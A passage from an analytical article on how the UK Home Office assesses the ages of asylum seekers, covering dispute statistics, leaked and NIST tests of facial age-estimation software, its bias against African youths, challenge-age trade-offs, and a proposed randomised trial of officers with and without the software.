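| Foundation's figures: people in adult accommodation or detention whom councils assessed | 755 of 1,454 | 52% |
| National figures: everyone first judged an adult | 326 of 1,885 | 17% |

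Even the last row isn't an error rate, because some people's ages were still unresolved. If all 377 people with pending cases turned out to be children, the share would rise from 17% to 37%. Another 936 people had no further assessment on record. Many may be adults who accepted the decision, but some could be children who did not know how to challenge it.

The figures also contain little information about adults whom officers accept as children. Between July 2025 and March 2026, officers accepted 1,363 people as children in their initial decisions, and nobody has an obvious reason to recheck most of those cases.

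People on both sides of the debate have applied a figure for disputed cases too widely. GMIAU, an immigration charity in Greater Manchester, says that "well over half" of officers' decisions are wrong, on the grounds that social workers overturn more than half of those that reach them. The politician Richard Tice wrote that 50% of the "children" turn out to be adults. Full Fact's *It’s not true that 50% of child asylum seekers turn out to be adults* points out that his figure covers resolved age disputes, and that officials don't dispute most children's ages.

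The older official statistics were also hard to interpret because they counted assessments instead of people. *Lost Childhoods* (2025), by the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, gives an example in which officers wrongly judge 100 children to be adults and social workers later correct every mistake. The statistics would have recorded 200 disputes, half resolved as adults and half as children. The Home Office now counts people.

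### The second assessment can also be wrong

All of these figures treat the later assessment as the right answer. Social workers have better evidence than border officers because they have more time and can ask about a young person's schooling, family and daily life. Even so, the chief inspector, Bolt (2025), in *Inspection report published*, described the later process as more careful but "still not guaranteed to get it right". A court can also overturn the later assessment, and the national figures exclude court decisions.

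The result may also depend on who does the assessment. In the nine months to March 2026, local authorities found that 28% of the people they assessed were adults, while the Home Office's National Age Assessment Board found that 58% of those it assessed were. The board may receive different or harder cases, so the gap does not show which is more accurate.

Errors in these assessments could make the true share of children considerably different from the recorded 57%. If social workers recognised 90% of children but also accepted 40% of adults as children, the true share would be only 34%. If they missed more children and accepted fewer adults, it could be higher than 57%.

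Some Home Office managers made too much of this uncertainty. Inspectors found that senior managers at the Kent unit, where officers make most initial decisions, "did not accept that there was any learning to take" from cases that local authorities overturned. The Home Office argues that the two kinds of assessment are too different to compare directly. That is a good reason not to treat every reversal as an officer's error, but it doesn't justify ignoring hundreds of them. Bolt called it "obtuse and vexing" to argue that, because these decisions are matters of opinion, none of them are wrong.

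In its reply to the inspection, the Home Office (2025) said it was still planning to evaluate officers' training and deciding which baseline figures to collect. It had also begun to send councils the reports of initial decisions more routinely. This may help social workers, but they can then know the officers' verdict before reaching their own. If, from 2027, those reports include the software's estimate, the estimate could influence both the original decision and the later one used to judge it, which would be incorporation bias.

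### What the software tests measured

The Home Office compared seven age-estimation algorithms in an internal report dated April 2025. It refused to release the report, but journalists obtained a leaked copy for Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*, an investigation published with WIRED and The Independent.

The test used 2.5 million images, mostly visa and residence-permit photographs. About 500 people in the test had photographs from their first encounter with officials, which is when officers usually raise doubts about age. Those photographs were "routinely worse" in quality than photographs of the same people taken months later. Many asylum seekers may also look older because of stress or a hard journey. The Home Office could not tell whether this or the poor photographs contributed more to the inaccurate estimates.

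On average, the best supplier's software estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. Its average error was twice as large for men from Sub-Saharan Africa as for other groups, and it was 4.6 years for girls from the region. An error of that size could make a 14-year-old appear to be an adult. Sub-Saharan Africans were also the largest group among people whose ages officials questioned in 2025.

The huge number of visa photographs makes those results precise, but not the results for border photographs. Even if 100 of the 500 people in the border photographs were 17, and the software classed 40 of them as adults, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 30% to 50%. Some of their recorded ages may also be uncertain, because people who arrive without documents may have only a claimed or assigned date of birth.

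In May 2026, the Home Office chose Cognitec, a German company, to supply the software. It is unclear whether Cognitec was the best supplier in the leaked report, so Lighthouse Reports analysed NIST's separate tests of the algorithm that Cognitec submitted in April 2026. The algorithm classed more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults when it used webcam photographs taken by US border officers, and more than a third when it used better photographs from immigration interviews.

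In the border result, the software must have overestimated the ages of most of the 16-year-olds, typically by more than a year. Random errors alone would not explain the result, because if overestimates and underestimates were equally common, fewer than half of the 16-year-olds would have got an estimate of 18 or more.

The NIST figures cover only 16-year-olds and 25-year-olds, so they do not show how often Cognitec's software mistakes a 17-year-old for an adult or a 19-year-old for a child. The photographs come from American officials, and British photographs may be better or worse. The two-thirds figure is also based on a cut-off of 18, which the Home Office may not use.

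### The challenge age and its cost

A higher cut-off protects more children, but more adults fall below it. With a challenge age of 21, for example, the software would support treating someone as an adult only if its estimate was 21 or more.

The table shows the effect for hypothetical software with an average error of 2.5 years, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve and that overestimates are as common as underestimates.

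| Challenge age | 17-year-olds classed as adults | 20-year-olds not classed as adults | 24-year-olds not classed as adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 26% | 3% |
| 21 | 10% | 63% | 17% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 94% | 63% |

A 20-year-old whose estimated age falls below a website's challenge age can usually show a passport. An asylum seeker at the border may have no document, so officers have to treat the person as a child or rely on their own judgement. The same challenge age can therefore cause a small inconvenience online but a serious safeguarding problem in asylum accommodation.

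If the software overestimates age more for some groups than for others, a higher challenge age reduces the number of mistakes but can increase the ratio between the groups' error rates. Lighthouse Reports found that, with a cut-off of 18, Cognitec's software was more than twice as likely to class a 16-year-old from West Africa as an adult as one from Eastern Europe. With a cut-off of 24, it was more than ten times as likely.

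A fixed bias can produce this pattern. Suppose estimates for 16-year-olds average 16 in one group and 19 in another, with a standard deviation of three years in both. With a cut-off of 18, the software classes 25% of the first group and 63% of the second as adults. With a cut-off of 24, the shares are 0.4% and 4.8%. The ratio rises from 2.5 to about 12, while the gap shrinks from 38 percentage points to about four. The higher cut-off protects children in both groups, but nearly all the remaining mistakes affect the second group.

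### When two officers see the same estimate

A software error affects a child only if it changes what the officers decide. The current rule offers some protection because two officers must reach the same conclusion independently. If both see the same software estimate, one error can mislead them both.

This example assumes that each of two officers, working alone, would wrongly judge 17-year-olds to be significantly over 18 in 30% of cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 9% of cases. The example also assumes that an officer who sees the software's verdict copies it half the time and otherwise decides as before. The table shows how many of these children the officers would treat as adults, based on the software's error rates from the earlier example for challenge ages of 18 and 21.

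| Who sees the software's verdict | Challenge age of 18 | Challenge age of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither officer | 9% | 9% |
| One officer | 10% | 6% |
| Both officers | 17% | 6% |

Depending on the challenge age, the same software could nearly double the number of wrong decisions or reduce it by about a third. Showing the software's verdict to only one officer would avoid most of the increase and keep the reduction.

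These figures are too optimistic if officers and software tend to misjudge the same children. Some evidence suggests they do. *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated* (2022) compared people with the leading age-estimation software of the time. The software was less accurate, but its overall pattern of errors was similar. For example, both people and software overestimated the age of smiling faces. Today's software is better, but it still works from the face. If a child's features mislead an officer, an estimate based on the same features may confirm the mistake and make the officer more confident about it.

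Officers probably also differ in how well they can judge an estimate. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a face recognition study in which nearly 4,000 people took a standard test. The algorithms agreed most with the people who scored highest. David Dobolyi, who led the study, argues that organisations should measure how good each reviewer is, as they would with an AI model.

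Neither study gave people AI advice, and recognising a face is a different skill from judging an age. The studies help explain why an estimate might be a poor second opinion, but they don't show how often officers would follow a wrong estimate. The experiments with radiologists and fact-checkers suggest that officers could both accept bad estimates and reject good ones.

### Is the software better than what officers do now?

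The Home Office can reasonably argue that critics should compare the software with the present process rather than with a perfect test. Officers already judge age from appearance and demeanour, often in a hurry. An estimate takes seconds, involves no medical procedure, and costs far less than an X-ray or MRI scan. Bolt warned that making no initial assessment could encourage more adults to claim to be children. The Home Office has asked the National Physical Laboratory to review its tests and trials, and says officers will always treat people as children when their age is uncertain.

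Some critics would accept a limited role for the software. According to EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation*, the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium says the software could help with initial decisions if it remained advisory and independent experts had validated it first. The consortium doubts that anyone has tested it on children like those it would assess, many of whom have experienced hunger, illness or trauma.

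Others want the Home Office to abandon the plan. Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) cites the poor results for Africans. Collings's *EFF Joins 60+ Groups Urging the UK to Halt Face Estimation* (2026) reports that more than 60 organisations wrote to the border security minister in June 2026 to object. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch also argues that the officer's final say offers little reassurance because of automation bias.

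The plan has also drawn complaints about secrecy. The Home Office closed its scientific advisory committee on age estimation days before announcing the plan. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the committee, suspects that ministers wanted to avoid criticism, because it "would have been quite damning". The Home Office had argued that the members' expertise was not relevant. In October 2026, the campaign group Foxglove said in *Email Shabana Mahmood* that the home secretary was refusing to publish the official impact assessments.

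The evidence of bias is strong enough to rule out relying on the software alone with a cut-off of 18, but it does not show whether officers would do better with an estimate and a well-chosen challenge age. The published results are for algorithms alone, and the Home Office's guide mentions no comparison of officers with and without the software.

### A trial of officers with and without the software

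The Home Office could begin away from the border, with recorded interviews of young people from similar backgrounds whose dates of birth are documented. Officers would judge each person's age and would see the software's estimate in a random half of the cases. As with other seeded cases, researchers could include wrong estimates without putting anyone at risk. But judging age from a recording is different from meeting someone who has just arrived, so a trial at the border would still be necessary.

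A computer could randomly assign each person whose age officers doubt either to the current process or to one in which officers also see an AI estimate of the person's age. Officers would record their own judgement before seeing the estimate, so researchers could measure how often it changed an officer's mind. In a third group, only one of the two officers would see the estimate, to test whether this prevents both from making the same mistake.

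Everyone the officers treated as an adult would then need a full assessment, whether or not they disputed the decision. Assessing all of them would remove the main problem with the inspectorate's figures, which cover only people who objected. The social workers should not know which group the person was in, the software's estimate or the officers' reasoning.

Researchers would not have to reassess the people whom officers treated as children, because the reasoning from the bail trial applies here. If full assessments confirmed 50 fewer adults in the group with the software, officers in that group would probably have treated about 50 more adults as children. Researchers should report this estimate separately from the number of children treated as adults, since people disagree about how to weigh the two mistakes.

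Such a trial is feasible. Of the 3,720 people first assessed in the second half of 2025, about 9% were judged adults and have since been found to be children. A trial would need about 1,200 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 9% to 6%. Officers make about 480 initial decisions a month, so enrolling 2,400 people would take about five months. At the current rate, officers would judge roughly 1,050 of them to be significantly over 18, and about half of those 1,050 would probably have had another assessment even without the trial. The trial would have to be larger if the full assessments were often wrong.

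The trial should also include a group of officers who follow a stricter rule without using the software. The Helen Bamber Foundation wants the Home Office to bring back its threshold from 2019 to 2021, when officers disputed a claim to be a child only if the person looked over 25. An estimate with a high challenge age might protect children mainly by making officers more cautious. If officers using the stricter rule made as few mistakes of both kinds as officers using the software, the Home Office could get the same benefit without the software.
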